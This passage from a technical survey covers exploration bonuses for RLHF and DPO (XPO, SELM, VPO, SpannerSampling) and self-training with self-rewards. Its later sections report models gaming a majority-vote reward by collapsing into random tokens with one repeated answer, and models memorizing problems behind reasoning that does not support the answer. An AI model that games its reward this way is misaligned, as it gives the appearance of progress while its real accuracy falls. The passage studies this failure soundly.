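Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with a published model from the same training pipeline. That model was trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, so it needed four times as many samples as XPO. It scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval and 23.1 on Arena-Hard. XPO beat it on Arena-Hard, but so did the DPO control with two responses per prompt, so the bonus doesn't explain XPO's advantage over the published model.

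The experiment also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It sampled both responses in each pair from the current model and applied the bonus to those responses instead of the base model's. The KL coefficient was 0.1, which is outside the range that Proposition 2.1 covers. The optimism weight was 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the last round was ordinary DPO.

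These weights are very small. When training starts, the DPO gradient weights each response's log-probability by $\beta/2=0.05$, about 5,000 times the weight of the bonus. The bonus's effect can still accumulate if it always acts in the same direction, but its small weight is another reason to want repeated runs before crediting it with the gains.

### SELM, VPO and later tests

Two other groups proposed similar bonuses just before XPO appeared. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduced SELM, and Cen and colleagues introduced VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization). Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, give the terms that each method adds to the loss in practice:

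| Method | Term to minimize, apart from its weight | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | Base model |
| SELM | $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ | Base model |
| VPO | $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$ | A fixed calibration distribution |

Since $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is fixed, VPO's term has the same gradient as the others for any given response, so the three methods differ mainly in which responses they make less likely. Their theoretical support differs more. According to Xie and colleagues, the SELM paper gives no bound on the number of samples, while VPO's bound covers only linear models and depends exponentially on the KL coefficient.

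Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind SELM and VPO doesn't produce optimism. That theory adds a bonus to the reward model's training objective for implying a high value $V$, and they prove that this bonus leaves the optimal model unchanged under a KL penalty. For instance, adding the same constant to every response's reward raises $V$ by that constant without changing the preferences or the trained model, so the bonus can increase without encouraging any exploration.

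The terms in the table avoid this problem because they depend on $V_\pi(x)-r_\pi(x,y)$, so a constant added to both quantities cancels. Li and colleagues therefore count the implemented versions of all three methods as valid special cases of their General Exploratory Bonus. They consider a bonus optimistic if it more strongly encourages responses that earlier models rarely sampled.

Later comparisons of these methods come from researchers who were proposing alternatives. They had no reason to favor XPO, but they may have tuned it less carefully than their own methods. Chen and colleagues used a similar Llama-3-8B model and again trained for three rounds. The first column below gives win rates on new prompts from the training distribution, and MT-Bench is a chat benchmark scored out of 10:

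| Method | Win rate on new prompts (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted, %) | MT-Bench | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.37 | 36.10 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.01 | 38.23 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.33 | 40.12 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

XPO's lead of 2.1 points on AlpacaEval is almost the same as in the original experiment, which makes a small real gain more likely. XPO was also slightly ahead on new prompts after every round, but slightly behind on MT-Bench.

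XPO's responses were about 4% longer than DPO's. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the log-probability of sampled responses tends to favor longer ones. Sharpening on log-probability has the opposite bias, toward short responses.

Li and colleagues compared all three bonuses with iterative DPO on two models. They measured win rates against the starting model and average scores from a reward model:

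| Method | Mistral win rate (%) | Mistral reward | Llama-3 win rate (%) | Llama-3 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42 | 0.7480 | 73.11 | 0.8050 |
| SELM | 77.56 | 0.7530 | 74.19 | 0.8126 |
| XPO | 79.71 | 0.7492 | 72.40 | 0.8119 |
| VPO | 78.57 | 0.7426 | 71.61 | 0.7971 |
| General Exploratory Bonus (highest win rate of three versions) | 81.00 | 0.7542 | 74.98 | 0.8080 |

None of the three earlier methods clearly beat DPO on both models. XPO had a higher win rate than DPO with Mistral and a lower one with Llama-3, while SELM did the opposite. Since XPO and SELM have the same bonus in theory, the gaps of about 2 points between them probably reflect chance or differences in settings. Both had slightly higher average rewards than DPO on both models.

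A test on difficult mathematics problems gives more encouraging evidence. Li and colleagues started with a set of 17,000 problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained on the remaining 12,000, with a program checking the answers. The figures are pass@16:

| Benchmark | DPO (%) | Three versions of the General Exploratory Bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.80 | 92.80–93.00 |
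| OlympiadBench | 57.78 | 64.59–65.78 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23 | 28.23–29.48 |

The gains are larger than in the chat experiments, as the theory predicts when good responses are rare. But the test didn't include XPO. The weight of the bonus ranged from 0.000005 to 50 across versions, so such a bonus will likely need tuning. Li and colleagues found that performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with training, and smaller ones made no difference.

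### When online DPO works without a bonus

Kim and colleagues argue that online DPO needs no exploration bonus, because each batch of labels improves the coverage of the next. This does not contradict Proposition 2.1, because their guarantee requires a first batch at least as large as the starting coverage, which can grow exponentially with the distance $R$ between the base model and the target. Since $R$ is roughly proportional to $1/\beta$, that batch may have to be exponentially large in $1/\beta$, the same exponential dependence as in Proposition 2.1.

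For example, suppose the target gives a good response half the time and the base model gives it 3.7 times in a million, as when $\beta=0.01$. Kim and colleagues' coverage measure is then about 67,000, so the first batch needs at least on the order of that many pairs. Once a model has sampled enough good responses, online DPO can improve quickly without a bonus. XPO is meant for the earlier stage, when the model may not have sampled any.

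Xie and colleagues state Proposition 2.1 for online DPO and extend it only to iterative and offline DPO. XPO solves the same two-response problem without needing exponentially many samples. Kim and colleagues therefore overstate the proposition when they describe it as showing that any learner starting from the base model, online or offline, needs exponentially many samples. They also cite a 2025 theorem by Foster and colleagues for this, which may support a broader limit.

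Before training, one can sample from the base model and check how often the labeller rates a response as good. If 1% of responses are good, a first round of 20,000 pairs should include about 400 pairs with at least one good response, so online DPO can learn from them without a bonus. If the rate is closer to one in a million, the round will probably contain no good responses, and a bonus is worth trying.

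## What exploration adds to self-improvement, and its computational cost

Selection can only teach a model responses that appear among its samples, and a long top response may appear only once in tens of thousands of draws. The DPO version of sharpening also learns from the base model's samples, so its guarantee depends on coverage as well. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that XPO can sharpen some models without good coverage, because it looks for responses that the base model rarely produces. However, their result is about the number of samples, and later theory shows that the computation needed still depends on coverage.

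### Replacing the labeller with the model's own log-probability

The sharpening version of XPO draws pairs of responses as before, but the base model replaces the outside labeller. For each pair, it supplies a number, the difference between its log-probabilities for the two responses. The next model then minimizes the squared loss from RLHF-Sharpening over all pairs so far, plus XPO's bonus for making the base model's responses less likely. (The published pseudocode has a minus sign before the squared loss, which would reward a model for fitting the scores badly. The proof uses a plus.)

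Exact scores matter here because XPO's guarantee for preference labels contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward. The least likely of $|\mathcal Y|$ possible responses has probability at most $1/|\mathcal Y|$, so its log-probability is at most $-\log|\mathcal Y|$. The exponential factor would then be at least $|\mathcal Y|$, making the guarantee no better than trying every response.

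Theorem 4.3 of Huang, Block and colleagues assumes a margin $\gamma$ between the top response and the rest, as the DPO theorem does. It also assumes that log-probabilities are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, and that $\Pi$ contains the power distribution for $\beta=\gamma/(2\log(2|\mathcal Y|/\delta))$. With probability at least $1-\rho$, XPO then produces an $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened model from

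$$m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\text{SEC}(\Pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\gamma^2\,\delta^2\,\epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples. The coverage coefficient does not appear. In its place is SEC, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which also underlies the more general of the two guarantees for the original XPO.

To define it, take any series of models $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ from $\Pi$, and let $e_t$ be the error in the reward difference that $\pi_t$ implies between two responses. The coefficient is the largest possible value of

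$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_t[e_t]\big)^2}{\max\big\{\lambda,\;\sum_{i<t}\mathbb{E}_i[e_t^2]\big\}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ averages over pairs with one response from $\pi_i$ and one from the base model, and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The numerator is large if $\pi_t$ misjudges its own responses. The denominator is large if the earlier models' responses would already have exposed the mistake. A term is therefore large only if a model is wrong in a way that the earlier data missed, and the sum roughly counts how many such surprises are possible.

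If all the models in $\Pi$ depend on the same 50 features, there can be only about 50 surprises, up to a logarithmic factor, because learning the weight on a feature improves predictions for every response that has it. If each response's score can be adjusted independently, every response can be a surprise.

The theorem is less practical than the formula suggests. For 200-token responses, a vocabulary of 50,000, $\gamma=1/3$ and $\delta=0.4$, the required $\beta$ corresponds to a power distribution with an exponent of about 13,000. The formal bound also includes the factor $R_{\max}^2\log^2(|\mathcal Y|/\delta)$. Both $R_{\max}$ and $\log|\mathcal Y|$ grow at least in proportion to response length, so doubling the length multiplies this factor by at least about 16.

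### An example where exploration needs far fewer samples

Theorem 4.4 applies the result to linear softmax models, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of $d$ features minus a normalizing constant. If the base model has this form, the number of samples is polynomial in $d$, $1/\gamma$, $1/\epsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $\log|\mathcal Y|$.

Huang, Block and colleagues construct a case where this makes a very large difference. There is one prompt, and each response is a point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, at least 1/4 away from every other response. A response's coordinates are its features. The base model's weights point exactly at one response $y^\star$, so responses closer to $y^\star$ are more likely.

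With $d=50$, the sphere can hold over $10^{30}$ such points. The top response is at most $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely as any other, so selection would need more than $10^{29}$ samples to have a good chance of finding it. But the log-probability is linear in the features, so the scores of 51 suitable responses give 51 equations for the 50 weights and the normalizing constant. Solving them locates the top response even though the model has never sampled it.

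Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that the example is stylized. Sharpening is trivial when the weights are known, because multiplying them all by $1+1/\beta$ gives the power distribution. They consider the result meaningful because XPO does not need the weights in advance and because Theorem 4.3 applies to any class with a small SEC. The shortcut doesn't work for ordinary language models, where multiplying the final layer's weights only lowers the sampling temperature.

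The example also gives little reason to want the top response, because being ranked first is weak evidence that it is correct. The spacing of the points guarantees only that it is about 3% more likely than the next most likely response, and the model spreads its probability over a vast number of alternatives.

This is consistent with the earlier lower bound, under which sharpening needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient. XPO helps only when the scores of some responses help predict which other response is most likely, and the bound comes from a set of models that lack this property.

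Huang, Block and colleagues attribute XPO's advantage to the structure that SEC measures. XPO also looks up the base model's probability for responses that other models generated, which isn't allowed in the lower bound's setting, but they expect the bound to hold even for algorithms that can look up any response's probability. XPO's reliance on a margin doesn't seem to explain the advantage either, because the hard prompts behind the lower bound already have a top response about twice as likely as any other.

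### Why fewer samples can still take a lot of computation

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures an algorithm's data use and computation separately. Data use is the number of responses for which the algorithm requests a reward, and computation is the number it samples from a model, whether or not it requests their rewards. The paper studies linear softmax models with rewards from an outside source, such as a program that checks proofs.

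Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the target model's probability of a response and the base model's:

$$C_{\text{target}}=\max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

If there is one prompt and the target always gives the same response, this equals the coverage coefficient for that response.

Suppose that rewards differ by at most 1 and that there are at least $1/\beta^3$ features. Theorem 2.1 then says that, in the worst case, any algorithm must either request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses or sample on the order of

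$$\min\big\{C_{\text{target}},\;e^{1/(2\beta)}\big\}$$

responses. The exponential term is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.05$ and about 72 billion for $\beta=0.02$. Exploration can therefore reduce the number of rewards, but it can't avoid a long search when the base model's coverage is poor.

In the proof, there is one good response that the base model almost never gives. An algorithm can find it by drawing about $C_{\text{target}}$ samples from the base model, or by trying different weights until a model produces it often. But only weights that point in nearly the right direction work, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

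This is probably the 2025 theorem that Kim and colleagues cite. It supports their claim about exponentially many samples when the samples are generated responses, but not when they are labelled ones.

Foster and colleagues do not prove the theorem for self-rewards. For self-improvement, the max-cut construction already gives a similar warning.

They also show that XPO can't be both data-efficient and fast in general, even when coverage is good. Theorem 4.1 covers any algorithm, including online DPO and XPO, that requests rewards only for responses sampled from models in the class it is training. If the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, is true, no such algorithm can both use an amount of data polynomial in $d$ and $1/\beta$ and run in time polynomial in $d$ and $e^{1/\beta}$.

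In the construction behind this result, each response corresponds to a clause in a hard logic problem, except for one useless response. Every model in the class nearly always gives the useless response unless its weights satisfy a large share of the clauses, so finding a model worth sampling from means solving the logic problem. Changing the loss doesn't help, because the difficulty is in finding the weights. This is again a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that gradient descent on XPO's loss will fail for a particular language model.

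### SpannerSampling and token-level exploration

Foster and colleagues avoid this obstacle with an algorithm called SpannerSampling, which searches by sampling heavily from the base model. It has two phases.

The first phase draws many pairs of responses from the base model and computes the difference between the two responses' features. It requests rewards for a pair only if this difference lies in a direction that the pairs collected so far cover poorly. The number of rewarded pairs stays polynomial in $d$ however many pairs the algorithm draws, so it can search for rare kinds of response without requesting more rewards.

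In the second phase, the algorithm repeatedly fits a reward model to all the data and uses rejection sampling to get a new response that the reward model favors. Rejection sampling draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its predicted reward. The algorithm ignores predictions in directions that the first phase covered poorly, because an overestimated reward for a rare response could otherwise make rejection sampling take far more than $C_{\text{target}}$ draws.

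The table compares the costs of getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best KL-penalized reward, leaving out constants and logarithms and taking the largest reward to be 1:

| Algorithm | Responses with rewards | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | At least $C_{\text{target}}$ in the worst case | Two sampled responses per round, and an efficient training step |
| XPO | $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Two sampled responses per round, but no efficient training step in general |
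| SpannerSampling | $d^2/(\beta\min\{\varepsilon,\beta\})$ | $C_{\text{target}}/\beta^2$ times the square of the number of rewards |

SpannerSampling's computation is polynomial but can still be huge. With $d=10$, $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $C_{\text{target}}=1{,}000$, the formulas give 10,000 rewards and 10 trillion sampled responses. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing that data-efficient exploration is possible in polynomial time when coverage is good.

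SpannerSampling also doesn't amortize its search, because producing one response from the final model requires on the order of $C_{\text{target}}$ draws from the base model. One could fine-tune a model on SpannerSampling's outputs, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

Exploring token by token can reduce the computation much further. If the target model makes each token of a 200-token response at most twice as likely as the base model does, it can still make the complete response $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, times as likely. Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm whose computational requirements grow polynomially with the largest probability ratio for a single token, here 2, instead of the ratio for the complete response. It works backwards from the last position and learns which tokens are worth choosing after a given partial response. This requires restarting generation from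 partial responses, which is easy with a language model.

The improvement depends on the strong assumption that a linear softmax model can represent the target's next-token probabilities at every position. Like the lookahead factor in the power distribution, these probabilities depend on everything that could follow, which a simple function of the text so far may not capture. Foster and colleagues show that the assumption can fail even when rewards are linear in the features. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

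### Experiments with exploration bonuses

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, adapt the first phase of this approach to real models. As features they use the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next token, averaged over the response. If $h$ is the feature vector of a new response and $h_1,\dots,h_k$ are those of the responses selected so far, its novelty is

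$$h^\top\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_jh_j^\top\Big)^{-1}h.$$

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and the only response so far has features (1, 0). Another response with the same features has a novelty of 0.5, while one with features (0, 1) has a novelty of 1.

They first tested this measure without training. For most tasks, they sampled 6,400 responses per question, repeatedly picked the most novel one, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct answer. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, picking by novelty improved on random order by over 50% on GSM8K, MATH, a set of Python problems and the Game of 24. The benefit was largest on hard questions. The weakest models gained nothing or got worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative. Novelty also didn't help when the responses came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text looks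 novel too.

This kind of selection is useful when checking an answer takes a lot of work, but it can't help with sharpening on log-probability. Sampling a response already gives its log-probability, so one can pick the sampled response with the highest value. To help with sharpening, exploration has to change which responses the model generates.

Tuyls and colleagues also tried that, using novelty to adjust the next-token probabilities during generation. On 200 hard MATH questions, when both methods had few attempts, this solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling, but it solved more with over roughly 512 to 640 attempts. It also required at least one extra pass through the model for each token.

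For training, they added the novelty score to the correctness reward in GRPO, measuring novelty only against the other responses in the current group. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared four models on MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2024: the untrained model, ordinary GRPO, GRPO with the novelty bonus, and GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct responses. Ordinary GRPO had higher pass@$k$ than the untrained model for small $k$ but lower pass@$k$ for large $k$. The novelty bonus preserved or improved pass@$k$ at large $k$, with limited reductions at small $k$. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the novelty bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the ordinary GRPO model did in 256. The bonus for unlikely correct responses did slightly better than the novelty bonus on AIME up to about 64 attempts, and worse beyond that.

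GRPO shifted the model toward responses that were more likely under the base model on MATH, as sharpening would, while the novelty bonus shifted it toward less likely ones. The bonus can therefore counteract sharpening, which is a problem if sharpening is the aim. XPO's theory handles this conflict by setting a smaller optimism weight when there are more rounds.

A simpler approach is to count final answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) reports that its models gave fewer than 50 different answers per mathematics question on average, even over many samples. The paper adds a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ to GRPO, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question during training. The bonus is 1 the first time the model gives an answer and falls to 0.1 by the hundredth time.

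This bonus helped the model solve more training questions, but it didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that the model wasted effort on wrong answers it had already tried, since one attempt is enough to show that an answer is wrong. They tested two alternatives:

- **A constant baseline** subtracts a fixed number from the bonus. With a baseline of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus for its first three appearances and a penalty after its fourth.
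- **A batch penalty** discourages repeating an answer within the current batch of responses, regardless of how often it appeared earlier.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on a harder set, with three random seeds each, and averaged the results over four sets of competition problems. Both alternatives beat ordinary GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32, early in training and at the end. The exception was the constant baseline with Qwen, which had a lower pass@1 early on but a much higher pass@32. So exploration doesn't have to reduce single-response accuracy, though it may temporarily.

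In all of these training experiments, a program checked the answers, so a novel but wrong response earned no correctness reward. A self-reward can favor such a response.

There is much less evidence on XPO as a sharpening method. Huang, Block and colleagues did not test the XPO version on a language model. Tuyls and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that, to their knowledge, researchers had evaluated XPO and similar methods only on tasks with human-preference rewards. The case for XPO-based sharpening therefore rests on the theorems. A useful experiment would give XPO and best-of-N equal computation, then compare their responses' accuracy and log-probability under the base model. If XPO did not find likelier responses than best-of-N, its extra training would be hard to justify.

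## Repeated rounds and collapse

Whichever method produces a sharpened model, one can sharpen the result again, and most self-training runs do so many times. When the current model supplies both the log-probabilities and the reference for the KL penalty, the exponents multiply from round to round, as described earlier. With $\beta=1$, this is what happens to accuracy in the three-response example, where A gives the answer 15 and B and C both give 12:

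| Rounds | Exponent | Accuracy if 15 is correct | Accuracy if 12 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

In both cases the training is identical and the average self-reward rises, so a rising self-reward is not evidence that the model is getting better.

Keeping the base model as the reference slows this down. If the score still comes from the current model, each round changes the exponent from $\alpha$ to $1+\alpha/\beta$. The exponent grows by only one per round when $\beta=1$, and it approaches 2 without passing it when $\beta=2$.

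### What majority-vote training converges to

He and colleagues analyze a loop that uses majority vote as the self-reward. Each step samples $N$ responses to a prompt, gives a reward of 1 to those with the most common answer and 0 to the rest, and updates the model once. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer. Solving the KL-penalized problem exactly, with the current model as the reference, would raise it to

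$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With majority vote as the reward and $\beta=1$, the probability of answering 12 in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and 0.97 over three exact rounds. Using log-probability as the reward lowers it instead.

A real update covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance from $p$ to $p^{*}$. The convergence theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that $\eta$ stays above some fixed minimum. Then $p$ converges to 1, and once it is close, each update multiplies the remaining gap by about $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. (The theorem's main statement requires only that $p$ keeps rising, which isn't enough because $p$ could level off below 1. The proof in the appendix uses the stronger condition.) The final model always gives the majority answer and keeps the relative probabilities of the responses that lead to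 it, so B and C end up with 0.5 each. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result, in which the most likely response comes to dominate whether or not it is correct.

To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained separately on each of four MATH problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer started with a share of between 7% and 15%, rose to over 98% in 50 steps, and never changed. The vote is less stable with 8 samples, which is a more usual number. In the example, the answer 15 would win an eight-sample vote outright about 17% of the time.

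He and colleagues also claim that all the self-rewards they study sharpen the base model's initial distribution. They argue that more likely responses earn higher rewards, so training makes them even more likely, which preserves the gap in reward. They call this argument a proof sketch and exclude self-certainty from it.

The argument has exceptions even among the rewards it is supposed to cover. Dividing log-probability by length can reverse the ranking of two responses. In the example, majority vote rewards B rather than A, even though A is more likely. It seems safer to conclude that these rewards all concentrate probability, but on different responses.

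Under the theorem's assumptions, a model ends up as accurate as its initial majority vote, which is usually better than a single response. In real training, accuracy can end much lower, and the theorem also doesn't predict this collapse.

### How accuracy rises and then falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 16 prompts per step and 32 responses per prompt. They measured accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. Peak accuracy was roughly double the base model's with each of the three training sets they tried. When the training set was MATH or older AIME problems, the method matched the best results from training on correct answers.

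The third training set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 harder competition problems. On it, the method reached about 75% of the final performance of training on correct answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes through the data.

After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random tokens, followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this earns the maximum reward, because the model's answers always agree with each other. The convergence theorem does not cover this outcome because it applies to each prompt separately, and only if the prompt's majority answer never changes. In a real model, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so training can replace all the majority answers at once.

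He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early in training, majority vote matched or beat training on correct answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition. Accuracy then fell while the self-reward kept rising. They varied the training settings to see whether better tuning would prevent this:

| Setting for majority-vote training | Result |
|---|---|
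| One prompt per update | Collapse within 20 steps |
| 32 responses per prompt | Collapse within 180 steps |
| 16 responses per prompt | Collapse within 220 steps |
| 8 or fewer responses per prompt | Stable for one pass through the data |
| KL penalty with $\beta=0.005$ | Collapse about 40 steps later |
| Most stable settings combined | Collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes |

The first row is so unstable because each step collects responses to 64 prompts before any update, then updates on one prompt at a time. Most updates therefore use responses and votes from an earlier version of the model. Sampling more responses per prompt makes the vote more reliable but also speeds up the collapse. He and colleagues attribute this speedup to a stronger push toward the majority answer.

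He et al. suggest that the KL penalty did little because it competes with the self-reward and makes training oscillate. A simpler explanation may be that the penalty was too small. With a reward of 0 or 1 and $\beta=0.005$, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a rewarded response by $e^{200}$, even when the base model is the reference.

The failures also depended on the self-reward. Majority vote and self-certainty declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass. The other three rewards produced the very short or repetitive responses described earlier.

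He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable with self-rewards. Their experiments are good evidence that, when the training set is large, tuning usually only delays collapse. But self-certainty remained stable in several of their tuning runs, though with little improvement. Two changes that Shafayat and colleagues tried also helped.

Computing the majority answers once, from the base model, and using them as labels throughout training was much more stable than updating the labels, and performed about as well. A model can't match a fixed set of different labels by giving the same answer to every question. Fixed labels are also closer to the definition of sharpening, which uses the base model's score throughout.

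He et al. kept both the responses and the labels fixed, making 1,024 updates on a single set of responses from the starting model. The self-reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. Old labels can be reused, but the responses should come from the current model.

The other change was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. These prompts can be identified without correct answers by choosing those with the largest majorities. The model kept improving over three passes and performed about as well as one trained on the full set with correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, a model can earn reward more easily by becoming consistent than by learning to solve them.

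### Small training sets and wrong votes

He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO for 600 steps of 32 prompts each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended with a high self-reward and falling accuracy. In three repeats, every run on 512 problems collapsed and no run on 32 did. The model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence from the base model of 0.057, about half that of the model trained on 512.

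Shafayat and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Once all the responses to a prompt agree, none of them beats the group's average reward, so the prompt no longer changes the model. With a small training set, this soon happens for every prompt. A large one keeps supplying prompts on which the responses disagree, so training keeps pushing the model toward an answer that works for every prompt.

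This makes self-training safer when one only needs answers to a small, known set of questions. Test-time training applies the loop to those questions without using their answers. When He et al. did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up on both AMC and AIME 2024. Shafayat et al. compared majority votes before and after test-time training and found smaller gains, because the base model's majority vote was already strong.

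Training can help even when nearly all the majority answers are wrong. He et al. picked 32 DAPO problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the vote. After about 100 steps, every majority answer used in training was wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

Their single-problem experiments showed something similar. Training mostly made the model more confident in its existing answer. But when they trained separately on six problems whose highest-scoring responses were mostly wrong, the answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Training directly on those two problems had also corrected their answers, so they were favorable test cases.

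*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that explaining such gains requires looking at the whole batch. Each update adds up the changes suggested by many prompts. If wrong labels change the parameters in unrelated directions, the combined size of $B$ such changes grows like $\sqrt B$, while the combined size of changes that share a direction grows like $B$. For example, a hundred unrelated changes of size 1 add up to about 10, compared with 100 if they all point the same way. Wrong labels can therefore mostly cancel out even when they are common.

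They measured this by computing one set of updates from majority votes and another from correct answers, using the same responses. In a batch of 256 prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 had a wrong majority answer. The combined update from the whole batch still increased expected accuracy on 82% of those 76. At practical batch sizes, a prompt's own contribution was less than 1% of the change in its output, so the other prompts largely determined that change.

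They also changed correct labels deliberately, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Below, a value of 1 means that the update points in the same direction as one from correct labels, after adjusting for sampling noise:

| Share of labels changed | Changed at random | Changed according to response length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 are due to estimation error. Random errors at a rate of 30% did no measurable harm to the direction, but the same number of errors reversed it when they followed a shared rule. The pattern of errors can therefore matter much more than their rate.

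The effect also appeared in training. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes for 20 steps, then tested it on 66 hard held-out problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong. The trained model's majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as random variation between samples would produce.

This account probably doesn't fully explain the results of He and colleagues. Almost all the labels in their 32-problem experiment were wrong, and the single-problem runs had no other prompts to offset a wrong label. Learning to finish with an answer in the expected format may explain part of those gains. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

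The same reasoning suggests why long runs fail. Giving one answer to every question is an error shared across all prompts, so larger batches won't remove it. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from majority voting accumulated slightly faster over nine training steps than unrelated errors would. Training on correct labels had a clear advantage over training on majority-vote labels within 20 steps. On MATH500, correct labels raised majority-vote accuracy with 64 samples from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for majority-vote labels.

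### Using the collapse as a test

Models differ in how long they can train this way before collapsing. With majority votes on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by about step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200. A Qwen model of the same size that had already trained on long chains of reasoning did not collapse during the run. Larger models did not always last longer, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base.

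He et al. propose using how long a model takes to collapse to predict how much it would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. They define the collapse step as the first step at which fewer than 1% of responses receive the reward that the correct answer would give them. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, models that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024. The collapse step predicted this gain better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

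To reduce the compute needed for the test, they used one prompt per update, which makes the models collapse sooner but largely preserves their ranking. With this setup, the seven models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The seven tests used about 1.2 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.7 billion for training all the models on correct answers.

The measure is promising for choosing a base model, but the evidence covers only seven models, whose collapse steps fall into two widely separated groups. It may therefore be better at separating weak candidates from strong ones than at ranking similar models. He et al. also say the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition compares the self-reward with the true reward, and computing the true reward requires correct answers.

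A rapid rise in training reward may also be a sign of memorization. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its highest reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH500 by then. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. They found that models whose reward rose quickly tended to memorize the training problems, often reaching correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them.

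### Loops with an outside check

A program that compares answers with an answer key applies the same standard in every round, so a model can't raise its score by agreeing with itself. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study a simple loop with this kind of check. In each round, the model answers $n$ sampled questions once each and is then fine-tuned on its correct answers.

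A model with accuracy $x$ produces about $nx$ correct answers, so a better model has more training data in the next round. Leaving out a small correction for sampling, the guaranteed accuracy after that round is

$$F(x)=1-\gamma-\frac{K}{\sqrt{nx}},$$

where $K$ collects the constants and $\gamma$ bounds the share of questions on which the model does far worse than average. The last term is the error from learning with limited data.

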